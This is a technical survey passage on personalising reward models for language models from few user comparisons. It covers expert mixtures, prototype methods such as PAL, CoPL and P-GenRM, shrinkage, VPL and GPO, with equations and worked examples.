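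Accuracy for new users rose as the number of training users increased from 20 to 100, in line with the theory. However, the researchers lengthened training in proportion, so that each user contributed about the same number of examples. The experiment therefore shows that adding users and training together improves accuracy, but it does not test whether a fixed number of examples is better collected from many users or from few.

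None of the users in these experiments were individual people. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models stood in for the users, and the researchers trained on all but one and adapted to the one left out. They kept only examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. With 50 comparisons, the reward features matched or beat the shared model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that the advantage would be larger with real people, whose preferences vary more than those of models trained on pooled data. Lee and colleagues' refit of LoRe gives little support for this so far, as LoRe lost 0.5 points on PRISM and gained 0.6 and 2.0 points on Reddit TLDR.

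### Sparse experts and the cost of readability

The mixture of 20 scoring functions that Wang and colleagues built takes a different route to readable features. Each function, or expert, is a linear layer on a frozen reward model, and a small network called a router chooses their weights from the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

The weights $\pi_k(x)$ are non-negative and sum to one. The experts learn from ordinary comparisons with no record of who made them. Personalisation adjusts only the router, so the same user can have different weights for a mathematics problem and a request for advice.

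For each comparison, training minimises

$$-\log \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

which averages the experts' predicted probabilities instead of their scores. The loss can be low if the experts with most of the weight are right, whatever the others predict, so experts have room to differ. In practice they hardly did until Wang and colleagues added three penalties:

- A sparsity penalty on the entropy of the weights for each prompt pushes the router to rely on a few experts at a time.
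- A balance penalty rewards high entropy in the weights averaged over many prompts, which stops the router from sending everything to the same expert.
- A diversity penalty on the squared correlation between experts' score gaps discourages them from ranking responses alike.

The diversity penalty did most to make the experts specialise. On a dataset of Reddit answers, with only the other two, the router was selective and used all five experts, but the experts' score gaps still had an average correlation of 0.78, and an expert's accuracy on its own topic was only 0.06 points above the average expert's. Adding the diversity penalty cut the correlation to 0.01 and raised that advantage to 5.77 points, but overall accuracy fell from 71.39% to 69.62%. Most of the drop was on broad academic and professional questions, where the router often failed to pick the best expert.

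Wang and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy on other data. Compared with the same mixture trained without penalties, accuracy was 1.04 points lower on a general collection of preference data and 0.88 points lower on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). With a larger base model, accuracy on the general collection was 0.08 points higher with the penalties than without them.

Their stronger claim is that the same penalties improve personalisation. The test uses Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset in which the better response under one criterion is the worse one under another. That design favours any model that can reverse its usual ranking. A single shared model scored below 50% on five of the seven target preferences, including 18.5% on creativity. Reversing its scores on those five, which requires only one weight of +1 or −1 per preference, would raise its average from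 45.2% to 72.6%. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each setting, and the other columns show reported accuracy after adapting the router on 50 comparisons.

| Base model and training data | Mixture without penalties | Sparse mixture | Single model, reversed where below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, general collection | 53.5% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 8B, general collection | 65.9% | 80.2% | 75.3% |
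| Llama 3B, LMArena votes | 78.7% | 79.2% | 76.3% |

The reversal uses hindsight, but 50 comparisons would usually be enough to show the direction of a preference, so one signed weight would have done as well as 20 sparse experts in the main experiment. Much of the reported 25.81-point gain seems to come from overcoming the limit of non-negative weights. If all the experts rank two responses the same way, a router with non-negative weights cannot reverse that ranking, and the diversity penalty supplies experts that disagree. The result with the larger Qwen model suggests that sparse experts can do more than overcome this limit. With LMArena votes, the penalties made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

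The evidence on PersonalLLM is similarly modest. Averaged over five simulated users, adaptation raised the sparse mixture's accuracy by 2.47 points and lowered that of the mixture without penalties by 0.74 points. The sparse mixture had started lower, so it finished only slightly ahead, at 94.1% against 92.7%.

Five annotators found the prompts that activated a sparse expert significantly more coherent than those for the other models, but they did not rate the written descriptions of the experts significantly higher. The descriptions also help only a little in understanding an adapted model. When Wang and colleagues adapted the router to prefer innovative responses, the largest increase in weight went to the expert for questions containing "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise".

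## Grouping users into prototypes and borrowing from similar users

Three comparisons are too few to fit a reward function, but other people with the same tastes may already have supplied hundreds. Suppose a developer has found two groups of users, one that prefers short answers and one that prefers long ones, and that members choose their group's preferred length 80% of the time. A new user makes three choices between a short answer and a long one, and the developer assigns them to the group that agrees with most of those choices. The probability that this assignment is right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. The developer then gives the new user a reward function fitted to the whole group's comparisons, which also covers any other tastes that its members share.

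Three comparisons have only 2³ = 8 possible outcomes, so the choices alone can separate users into at most eight groups, and fewer if people sometimes answer carelessly.

Methods differ in how they connect a new user to earlier ones. Some assign each user to a single group. Others treat a user as a mixture of groups, such as 60% one and 40% another. A third kind uses no groups and links each user directly to others who made similar choices.

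*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) states the single-group design formally. Each user has a vector of preferences, everyone in a group has the same vector, and the developer doesn't know the groups or how many there are. The paper acknowledges that real members would be similar rather than identical. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) relaxes the requirement of identical vectors by letting two users share a group if they rank responses in the same order, even if one feels more strongly than the other.

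When data are scarce, fitting a separate model to each user and then grouping the models is difficult because the individual estimates are unreliable. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead fits one reward model to each group's pooled feedback and repeatedly refines both the models and the group assignments. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) compares methods for users who arrive one at a time. One method links each new user to all earlier users and cuts a link when the two users' estimated preferences differ by more than a threshold, which shrinks as choices accumulate. Another starts each new user on a model fitted to everyone's data, then moves them to the group whose model best predicts their choices.

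### PAL's ideal points and mixtures

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, treat each user as a mixture of K prototypes. In the first of their two versions, PAL-A, each prototype $p_k$ is an ideal point in the space of embeddings, and a user's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k, \qquad r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u)\rVert^2$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The learned function f, which all users share, maps prompts and responses into a space where distance reflects how different they seem to people. The closer a response is to the user's ideal point, the higher its reward. (Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their notation lower is better.)

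An ideal point can represent a taste for a moderate amount of something, such as length. A user whose ideal point is 200 words can prefer a 250-word response to both a 50-word and a 600-word one. Under a weighted sum of features, a user with a positive weight on length always prefers the longer of two otherwise equal responses.

In the second version, PAL-B, the prototypes depend on the prompt. Each is a function $g_k$ that turns the prompt into a preferred direction, and the reward measures how well the response matches the user's mixture of directions:

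$$r_u(x,y) = \Big\langle f(y),\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,g_k(x)\Big\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\langle f(y), g_k(x)\rangle$$

A single prototype can therefore favour brief answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. The right-hand side has the same form as LoRe, with each inner product as a reward feature and the same restriction on the weights. So a mixture of prototypes can be the same model as a weighted sum of reward features.

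For a new user, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the result can be, on average over new users, than with the best possible f, prototypes and weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where D is the length of the embedding, N is the number of training users and m is the number of comparisons from each user. The first term reflects errors in what all users share, and the second reflects errors in the new user's weights. To keep the second term constant, m has to grow in proportion to K. An earlier analysis of ideal points without prototypes required m to grow in proportion to D, which is often in the hundreds or thousands, whereas K may be below ten.

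The first term is small only if N is much larger than D². For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, D² is about 590,000, far more than the number of users in any dataset described earlier. The proof also assumes that f is linear and that users compare randomly drawn items. It gives an upper bound, so PAL can work with fewer users, but the theory does not guarantee it.

PAL's main text experiment used a version of Reddit TLDR in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, PAL reached 91.6% accuracy for new users and 92.8% for users in the training data. The rival method, P-DPO, reached 91.0% for training users but only 55.3% for new ones. Much of the 36-point gap for new users is because P-DPO treats them all alike. The test is also about as easy as personalisation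 can be, since each user's choices depend only on whether they prefer longer or shorter summaries. PAL did much worse in later comparisons on real users' choices.

### A new user between two prototypes

Assigning a user to the nearest prototype and treating them as a mixture can lead to opposite predictions. Take PAL-A with length as the only thing that matters, and two prototypes with ideal lengths of 100 and 500 words. A new user makes three choices:

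| Chosen | Rejected | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 140 words | Ideal length above 220 |
| 250 words | 350 words | Ideal length below 300 |
| 200 words | 500 words | Ideal length below 350 |

Each bound is the midpoint between the two lengths, because the user picks whichever is closer to their ideal. The 100-word prototype predicts two of the three choices correctly and the 500-word prototype only one, so single-group assignment puts the user in the 100-word group. A mixture of the two prototypes can place the ideal anywhere between 220 and 300 words. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the middle of that range, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 500 = 260.

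The user now chooses between a reply of 80 words and one of 300. Single-group assignment predicts the short reply, because the 100-word prototype is 20 words from it and 200 from the long one. The mixture predicts the long reply, because its preferred length of 260 words is 40 words from that reply and 180 from the short one.

If the user answered all three questions consistently, the mixture is right. But someone in the 100-word group who answered the first question carelessly would make the same three choices, and the single group is right for them. A mixture is better if tastes vary continuously and answers are reliable, while single groups are better if people fall into distinct types and answers are noisy.

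Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures cannot represent a user who lies outside the range of the prototypes. For example, a user whose ideal length is 700 words gets the closest available mixture, whose ideal is 500. Given a choice between 520 and 800 words, this user would choose 800, but the model predicts 520.

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared both designs against a single shared model on Reddit TLDR, using data from 34 real annotators. They used federated learning, in which each person's data stay on their own device and a server averages the models trained there. They then adapted the resulting model to each annotator's comparisons.

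| Starting model | Accuracy before adapting | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| One federated model | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| Four models, one assigned to each user | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| Four models, mixed for each user | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| One federated model, with groups sampled equally | 60.6% | 64.4% |

Both grouped designs were about six points less accurate than the single federated model. With 50 test comparisons from each annotator, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of test sample, though the figures come from a single training run. The last row's advantage over the second is too small to be sure of.

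Kim and colleagues argue that averaging across people who disagree teaches the model what distinguishes two responses, while their opposing views about which is better cancel out. The user's own data can then quickly teach the model which response that user prefers. In an experiment with 40 simulated users in four equal groups, the single federated model started at 50.4% accuracy, no better than guessing, and reached 93.5% after ten steps of adaptation. Separate models trained on the true groups started at 92.2% and fell to 91.5%.

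The annotators in these experiments averaged about 4,250 comparisons each, and the simulated users about 1,200 for training. Three comparisons from a new user would not reliably shift a neutral model towards that user's preferences, so the experiments are evidence against grouping users who have given plenty of feedback, but they provide little evidence about new users.

### CoPL's graph of similar users

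*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) connects users through the responses they have judged, instead of assigning each user to one group or a mixture of groups. Its graph has a node for every user and every response. A positive edge joins a user to a response they chose, and a negative edge joins them to one they rejected. Two users who have never judged the same response can still be connected through a third who shares a choice with each of them.

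Every user u and response y starts with a random embedding, $e_u$ or $e_y$. Information then passes along the edges. The message that a user receives from the set $\mathcal{N}_u^+$ of chosen responses is

$$m_u^+ = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{N}_u^+} \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u n_y}}\Big(W_1 e_y + W_2\,(e_y \odot e_u)\Big)$$

where $n_u$ is the number of responses the user chose and $n_y$ is the number of users who chose that response. Dividing by their square root stops popular responses and prolific users from dominating. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two embeddings entry by entry, which picks up what the user and the response have in common. Rejected responses send a similar message through different matrices. A neural-network layer combines both messages with the user's current embedding to give a new one, and responses update in the same way. After several rounds, the inner product of a user's embedding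 and a response's embedding predicts how much the user likes it, and training fits all of this with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The graph can score only responses already in it. To score new responses, Choi and colleagues train a language model as the reward model, with eight small sets of extra parameters. The user's embedding determines which of the eight the model uses.

Placing a new user requires no training. CoPL finds earlier users who chose at least one of the same responses and averages their embeddings, with weights

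$$\omega_u \propto \exp(\gamma_u/\kappa), \qquad \gamma_u = \sum_{(y^+,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(s_{u,y^+} - s_{u,y^-}\big)$$

The sum runs over the new user's comparisons, and $s_{u,y}$ is the graph's predicted score for earlier user u. $\gamma_u$ measures how likely u would have been to make the same choices as the new user, and κ controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. Suppose the new user makes eight choices, and one earlier user would have made each with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5. With κ = 1, the first gets (0.8/0.5)⁸ ≈ 43 times the weight of the second.

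Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users in four equal groups, each prioritising helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. Each user made 16 comparisons. On 100 new users, who also made 16 comparisons each, CoPL scored 61.6%, compared with 57.1% for PAL and 55.7% for a shared model. Separate models for the true groups, trained on every user's preference on every pair, reached 61.3%, so having to infer which users were similar did not lower CoPL's score. Replacing the weighted average of neighbours' embeddings with a plain average reduced the score to 59.9%, and fitting the new user's embedding to the 16 comparisons instead gave 59.2%.

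For users in the training data, the graph was 90.0% accurate at predicting held-out choices between responses it already contained, while the language model was 62.6% accurate for the same users on new responses. The test pairs differ, but the gap suggests that most of the remaining error came from evaluating new text rather than from wrong estimates of users' preferences. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models, with two and seven billion parameters, were too small to detect subtle differences between responses.

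CoPL also depends on many people judging the same responses. In this experiment, users' comparisons came from a fixed set of 25,993 pairs, so about six people judged each pair. In PRISM or Chatbot Arena, people write their own prompts and almost nobody else sees the responses, which would leave a new user with no neighbours. A developer could avoid this problem by asking new users a few questions from a standard set.

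### How P-GenRM builds its prototypes

P-GenRM compares written descriptions, so it does not need shared responses. The model writes an analysis of what a user wants in the current situation, based on the prompt, a few past choices and any stated preferences. Zhang and colleagues then build prototypes from these analyses in five steps.

1. **Embed the descriptions.** A small embedding model converts each description into a list of d numbers.

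2. **Cluster them.** K-means divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The final centres are the first version of the prototypes. At this stage they group descriptions with similar wording, which need not come from people who make similar choices.

3. **Weigh the past choices.** The refinement takes one comparison at a time and tries to predict it from the prototype and the user's history. Let $x_\tau$, $y_\tau^+$ and $y_\tau^-$ be the embeddings of a past prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. A learned layer combines $x_\tau$ with the difference $y_\tau^+ - y_\tau^-$ into a vector $o_\tau$, which represents what the user chose and in what context. For the current prompt $x_t$ and prototype $a_j$, the weight on each past choice is

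$$\alpha_\tau = \text{softmax}_\tau\left(\frac{o_\tau^\top x_t}{\sqrt d} + \rho\,\frac{o_\tau^\top a_j}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad v = \sum_\tau \alpha_\tau o_\tau$$

The softmax makes the weights positive numbers that sum to one. A past choice gets more weight if it resembles the current prompt or fits the prototype, and ρ sets how much fitting the prototype matters. The vector v summarises the user's relevant history.

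4. **Adjust the prototype.** The prototype, the prompt and the history combine into a single vector, whose inner product with each response serves as a score:

$$z = a_j + \lambda_1 W_1 x_t + \lambda_2 W_2 v, \qquad \Delta = z^\top y_t^+ - z^\top y_t^-$$

Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \lambda_{\text{cent}}\lVert a_j - \mu_j\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{tr}}\lVert a_j - a_j^{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

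The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which moves the prototype towards responses that its members choose and away from those they reject. The second keeps the prototype near $\mu_j$, the average of its cluster, so that it still represents the descriptions in that cluster. The third keeps it near its value before the update, which prevents sudden jumps.

5. **Reassign.** Each description moves to the nearest of the updated prototypes.

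It is hard to tell how much steps 3 and 4 contribute. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ could learn to predict the choices while the prototypes barely change. In their ablations, Zhang and colleagues removed stages of the reward model's training, but not this refinement.

Because P-GenRM clusters descriptions rather than people, the same user can belong to different prototypes in different situations. Someone who wants specific suggestions about music and several viewpoints on moral questions can borrow from different people for each. But the clusters may partly reflect topics. Three choices cannot single out one of dozens of prototypes, so much of the information used to place a new user has to come from the text of the prompts and responses or from stated preferences. Two people who discuss ethics may therefore be grouped together even if they want opposite things from the answers.

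Zhang and colleagues chose the number of prototypes by measuring how many independent directions the descriptions vary in. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the centred matrix of embeddings, from largest to smallest, the share of variance that the first k directions retain is

$$R(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

With singular values of 3, 2 and 1, for instance, the first two directions retain 13/14, or 93%, of the variance. Zhang and colleagues found that retained variance rose little after 50 directions, so they chose 50 prototypes, which also gave the best accuracy of the numbers they tried. Retained variance is only a rough guide because the number of clusters can differ from the number of directions. Kim and colleagues' four simulated groups, for example, come from only two differences in style, like the four corners of a square.

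### Group sizes and minorities

The 50 groups on PRISM range from 18 to 930 samples, with a median of 105. To check whether P-GenRM is less accurate on small groups, Zhang and colleagues computed its accuracy in each group and averaged the results, so that every group counted equally. This gave 65.21%, almost the same as the 65.32% over all samples. A shared reward model with 70 billion parameters scored lower on both measures, with 60.64% averaged over groups and 63.44% over all samples.

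P-GenRM's accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58.1% to 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone could explain that much variation. If the true accuracy were 65% in every group, the standard error would be 4.7 points for a group of 105 samples and 11.2 points for a group of 18. So there is no sign that P-GenRM is less accurate for small groups.

But these small groups are made up of descriptions that P-GenRM wrote. If it describes an unusual user as typical, that user's samples go into a large group, where errors on them barely change the accuracy. Suppose 30 of the 930 samples in the largest group come from such users, and the model gets only 30% of them right. If it gets 67.2% of the others right, the group's accuracy is still 66%. The test can therefore detect poor predictions for users whom P-GenRM describes as unusual, but not for unusual users whom it describes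 as typical.

The results are less reassuring when the minority is defined by people's actual preferences. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used the 15% of PersonalLLM's simulated users with the least common preferences as the minority. A shared model scored 56.7% for this group and 87.9% for everyone else. P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each user, narrowed the gap, scoring 70.3% and 89.3%. Two other personalised models, VPL (50.3%) and GPO (34.0%), scored lower for the minority than the shared model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training on everyone's comparisons together, which lets common preferences dominate even when the model can represent rare ones.

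Training further on the minority alone raised accuracy for the minority to 86.7% but lowered it for the majority to 74.5%. PAFO therefore trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one model to reproduce the relevant specialist's score gap for each comparison. The combined model was 75.0% accurate for the minority and 91.1% for the majority. PAFO needs group labels only during training.

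Kim and colleagues found that groups of unequal size also slow adaptation. When two of their four simulated groups had 15 users each and the other two had five each, the federated model reached about 62% accuracy after ten steps of adaptation. Drawing users equally from each group during training raised this to 92.4%. Training for twice as long raised it to 90.6%, so the imbalance mainly delayed learning. Their method finds the groups by checking which of several models best predicts each user's choices, and it recovered all four exactly. Groups found this way would better test whether P-GenRM neglects minorities, but most PRISM users have supplied few comparisons that could be used to find them.

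## Inferring a new user's preferences from a few comparisons

Three comparisons can separate new users into at most eight groups. Picking one of P-GenRM's 50 prototypes from choices alone would take at least six comparisons, because five can distinguish only 32 prototypes. Six would be enough only if each comparison split the remaining prototypes almost evenly and the user never answered carelessly.

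Careless answers raise the number considerably. If an answer matches the user's stable preference with probability q, it carries at most

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when q = 1 but only 0.28 bits when q = 0.8, the rough estimate from the people who repeated their comparisons after three days. Singling out one of 50 equally likely prototypes takes log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, so doing it reliably needs about 20 comparisons, however good the questions are. Ordinary questions are less informative still. If 90% of users prefer the same response, even a perfectly reliable answer carries only 0.47 bits on average.

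A model does not always need to find the right prototype, because several prototypes may lead to the same next response. It can also use evidence other than comparisons. A prompt shows what the user is interested in, and a user who asks for short answers directly states a preference that might otherwise take a dozen comparisons to infer.

### Pulling an estimate towards the average

When a user has supplied little evidence, the population average is a sensible first guess. Shrinkage combines this average with an estimate fitted to the user's own comparisons:

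$$\hat w_u = \omega\, w_u^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\,\bar w, \qquad \omega = \frac{t}{t+V}$$

Here ω is the individual share, t is the variance of the true weights between users, and V is the sampling variance, which measures how much the estimate from the user's own comparisons would change from one set of comparisons to another. This value of ω minimises the expected squared error, ω²V + (1 − ω)²t. The first term is the error from noise in the user's few choices, and the second is the error from treating the user as average.

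For example, if a single weight on brevity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across users, then t = 0.25. If the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit of brevity and the user is close to indifferent, the Bradley-Terry model gives V ≈ 4/n after n comparisons. The last three columns of the table show the expected squared error of three ways to estimate the weight.

| Comparisons | Individual share | Own estimate only | Population average only | Shrinkage |
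|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 76% | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With five comparisons, estimating a user's preferences from their own comparisons alone gives more than three times the error of treating everyone alike. This would explain why the reward features that Barreto and colleagues trained did worse than a shared model until new users had supplied more than five comparisons. Shrinkage, which takes a weighted average of the individual and shared estimates, avoids that loss, but it removes only 24% of the error that comes from treating everyone alike. No other weighting of the two estimates can do better in this example.

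Shrinkage also makes the model slower to learn that a user's preference is the opposite of the average. Suppose the average weight on brevity is 0.4 and a user's own comparisons consistently give an estimate of −0.6. After five comparisons the combined estimate is 0.16, so the model still favours short answers. The estimate turns negative only at the eleventh comparison, and after fifty it is −0.36.

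A developer can estimate t, the variance in users' true weights, from earlier users. Their fitted weights vary because their tastes differ and because each fit is noisy, so t is roughly the variance of the fitted weights minus the average sampling variance. If the fitted weights vary no more than noise alone would produce, the estimate of t is zero and the model gives every user the average weights.

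When a user has several weights, penalising their distance from the average weights has a similar effect, but it does not guarantee an improvement. Eldagla and colleagues penalised deviations from a shared reward in this way, and adapting to five comparisons still lowered accuracy for new users by 1.24 points.

### Shrinkage tested on ratings

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to the way people use a rating scale. The method keeps a shared reward model r and predicts rater j's score for a response, from 0 to 100, as

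$$s_j = \alpha_j\, r(x,y) + \beta_j$$

The offset β is high for someone who rates everything generously, and the slope α is high for someone who spreads ratings widely. PEBS fits both numbers to each person's ratings by ordinary least squares, then shrinks each towards its population average with the formula above.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, fitting a single slope and offset to everyone gave a typical error of 25.52 points on held-out ratings. Fitting them separately for each participant reduced the error to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.33, 8.58% below the pooled fit's error.

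Accuracy on pairs of responses stayed at 68.34%, because adding the same offset to two scores, or multiplying both by the same positive slope, cannot change which is higher. Most of the gain came from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and offsets produce a gain even when the reward scores are randomly shuffled. So PEBS mainly learned how generously people rate, and the experiment does not test whether shrinkage helps to infer which responses they prefer. Shrinking the weights on several reward features could change the ranking, because those weights set how much each quality counts relative to the others.

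Separate fits needed about 20 ratings per person to match the pooled fit, while shrinkage beat the pooled fit with five or more but was worse with around three. The shrinkage formula is optimal only when t and V are known, and with three ratings a poor estimate of V may give an unreliable fit too much weight. Raj recommends using the pooled fit until a person has supplied five ratings. Even with all the available ratings, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters.

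### VPL and the collapse of its user vector

Fitting weights requires solving a small optimisation problem for each new user. A developer can instead train a network on data from many users to turn any user's comparisons directly into a personalised reward. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early version, called VPL.

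A frozen language model first converts each prompt and response into an embedding. A small network, the encoder, combines the chosen and rejected embeddings in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the results across the user's comparisons. The output is the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a hidden user vector z. The reward model then takes a sample of z as input alongside the response. A distribution suits this task better than a single vector because a few comparisons are usually compatible with several tastes.

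Training fits the encoder and the reward model together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid \mathcal{D}_u)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid \mathcal{D}_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, averaged over the encoder's distribution of vectors z for this user. The second term penalises that distribution for moving away from a standard normal, which is the same for every user. The penalty works much like shrinkage, since a user's vector moves away from the shared mean of zero only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

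Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who each judged responses by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user, a version built on GPT-2 reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for a shared model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which every type agreed, so the shared model had little to learn in the two-type test. Every test user also matched a type seen in training, so the encoder only had to identify which one.

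The researchers also tested VPL with unreliable answers. It still beat the shared model when they flipped 25% of the answers given to the encoder. When they flipped 50%, the answers carried no information and the two models did equally well.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) later identified a more basic problem. The encoder can end up producing the same distribution for every user, a failure known as posterior collapse. The penalty is then zero, and the reward model can still predict many choices from the prompt and response alone. With four types of user and a three-billion-parameter model, VPL's accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for a shared model. No component of the average user vector varied noticeably between users at any of the three penalty strengths tested.

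Kim and Kim's remedy starts from an imaginary user who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. In a simple dataset about pets where VPL worked, swapping the chosen and rejected responses reversed the sign of the encoder's mean and left its variance unchanged, whereas in a collapsed model the swap changed nothing. They added a loss that encourages opposite means and equal variances for each user and their imaginary opposite. They also replaced the normal distribution with a more flexible one and let the user vector's influence on the reward vary from user to user. Accuracy on the four types rose to 61.6%.

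Even when collapse is prevented, an encoder's output can vary a great deal between users without helping to predict their choices. With two types of user, 88% of the components of VPL's vector varied between users, yet its accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the shared model. The revised method reached 63.3%, a much smaller gain than with four types.

### GPO and later methods

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) dispensed with the user vector in *Group Preference Optimization*. Their method, GPO, trains a separate transformer to predict preference scores from examples in its input. Each example pairs the embedding of a prompt and response with the score that a group or person gave it. New items have a zero in place of the score, and the transformer predicts the missing scores.

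In each training step, GPO picks a group at random and splits its n examples into m context examples and n − m targets, with m also chosen at random. It then maximises

$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(s_i \mid e_{1:m},\, s_{1:m},\, e_i\big)$$

where $e_i$ is an embedding and $s_i$ its score. Repeating this over many groups and context sizes trains the transformer to generalise from however many examples it receives. The transformer has no information about position, so the order of the examples makes no difference, and each target's prediction depends on the context but not on the other targets. A new user's examples simply go into the input, with no further training.

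The data were answers to opinion surveys. GPO's predictions matched the answers of 22 US demographic groups 7.1% better than the next-best method, and those of 14 countries 8.4% better. The researchers also tested GPO on 100 individuals from each of 15 surveys. It received 12 of each person's answers and predicted the other 18, and it was the most accurate method across the topics. This is easier than predicting which of two long responses someone will prefer, because all of a person's questions concerned one topic, such as guns, and an answer chosen from several options can carry more than one bit of information.

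Neither method gained much over a shared model in predicting real users' choices between responses. When Cai and colleagues tested both on new PRISM users, GPO scored 64.2%, VPL 64.0% and the shared model 64.2%. On Reddit TLDR, with 100 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new one, GPO scored 68.0%, VPL 67.7% and the shared model 67.8%.

Lee and colleagues combined VPL's approach with reward features. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization, turns each comparison i into a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then merges them:

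$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

As in shrinkage, more certain evidence counts for more. Each reward feature has its own learned distribution in the same space as the user's, and the user's weight on a feature is larger when the two distributions are closer. Earlier users determine where the feature distributions lie, so even a user with little data benefits from what earlier users had in common. Inferring a new user's preferences takes one pass through the network and no optimisation. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, Reddit TLDR and PRISM.

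The merged variance does not fully capture uncertainty about a user, because it does not depend on whether the user's comparisons agree. Two comparisons with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 1 give a merged variance of 0.5, the same as if their means were equal. Contradictory choices affect only the mean, which ends up between the features and tends to spread the weights among them.

*PerSPL* (2026) adds unlabelled responses to the user's few comparisons. It estimates how each user would judge these responses and trains on the estimates as if they were real labels, so the same response can have different labels for different users. The extra text may improve how the model represents responses, but the estimated labels add no new evidence about what the user wants.

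It is also unclear how much VPL's comparisons help when other data from the user is available. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a ranker that used a profile of the user's content and no comparisons matched VPL within noise on data from Amazon, Yelp and Google. That test measured how much the selected text overlapped with a reference text, so it is weak evidence about preferences between chatbot responses.

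### Learning a good starting point

Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling returns to fitting weights for each user, but learns the initial weights from training users. As in LoRe, each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, but here there are only two features and the weights can be negative. To simulate adapting to a new user, the method splits each training user's comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).

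**The inner update** adapts the shared starting weights $w_0$ to one user with a single step on the support set:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u^{\text{support}}(w_0)$$

For one comparison, let d be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The step then becomes

$$w_u = w_0 + \alpha\big(1-\sigma(w_0^\top d)\big)\,d$$

Suppose $w_0$ = (0.5, 0.5), d = (2, −1) and α = 0.5. The starting weights give the user's choice a probability of 62%. The step changes the weights to (0.88, 0.31), which raises the probability to 81%. If the starting weights had already predicted the choice with near certainty, the step would hardly change them.

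**The outer update** measures the loss of the adapted weights on the query set and changes the starting point to reduce it. By the chain rule, one user's contribution to the gradient is

$$\nabla_{w_0} L_u^{\text{query}}(w_u) = (I-\alpha H_u)\,\nabla L_u^{\text{query}}(w_u)$$

where $H_u$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. The factor in brackets accounts for the way a different starting point would also have changed the inner step. Training therefore looks for weights that predict well after adaptation, even if they predict less well before it. The same outer update adjusts the two shared features.

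**Extra weight for hard users** keeps the majority from dominating the outer update. If a user's query loss is $L_u$, the method multiplies it by

$$\sigma\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

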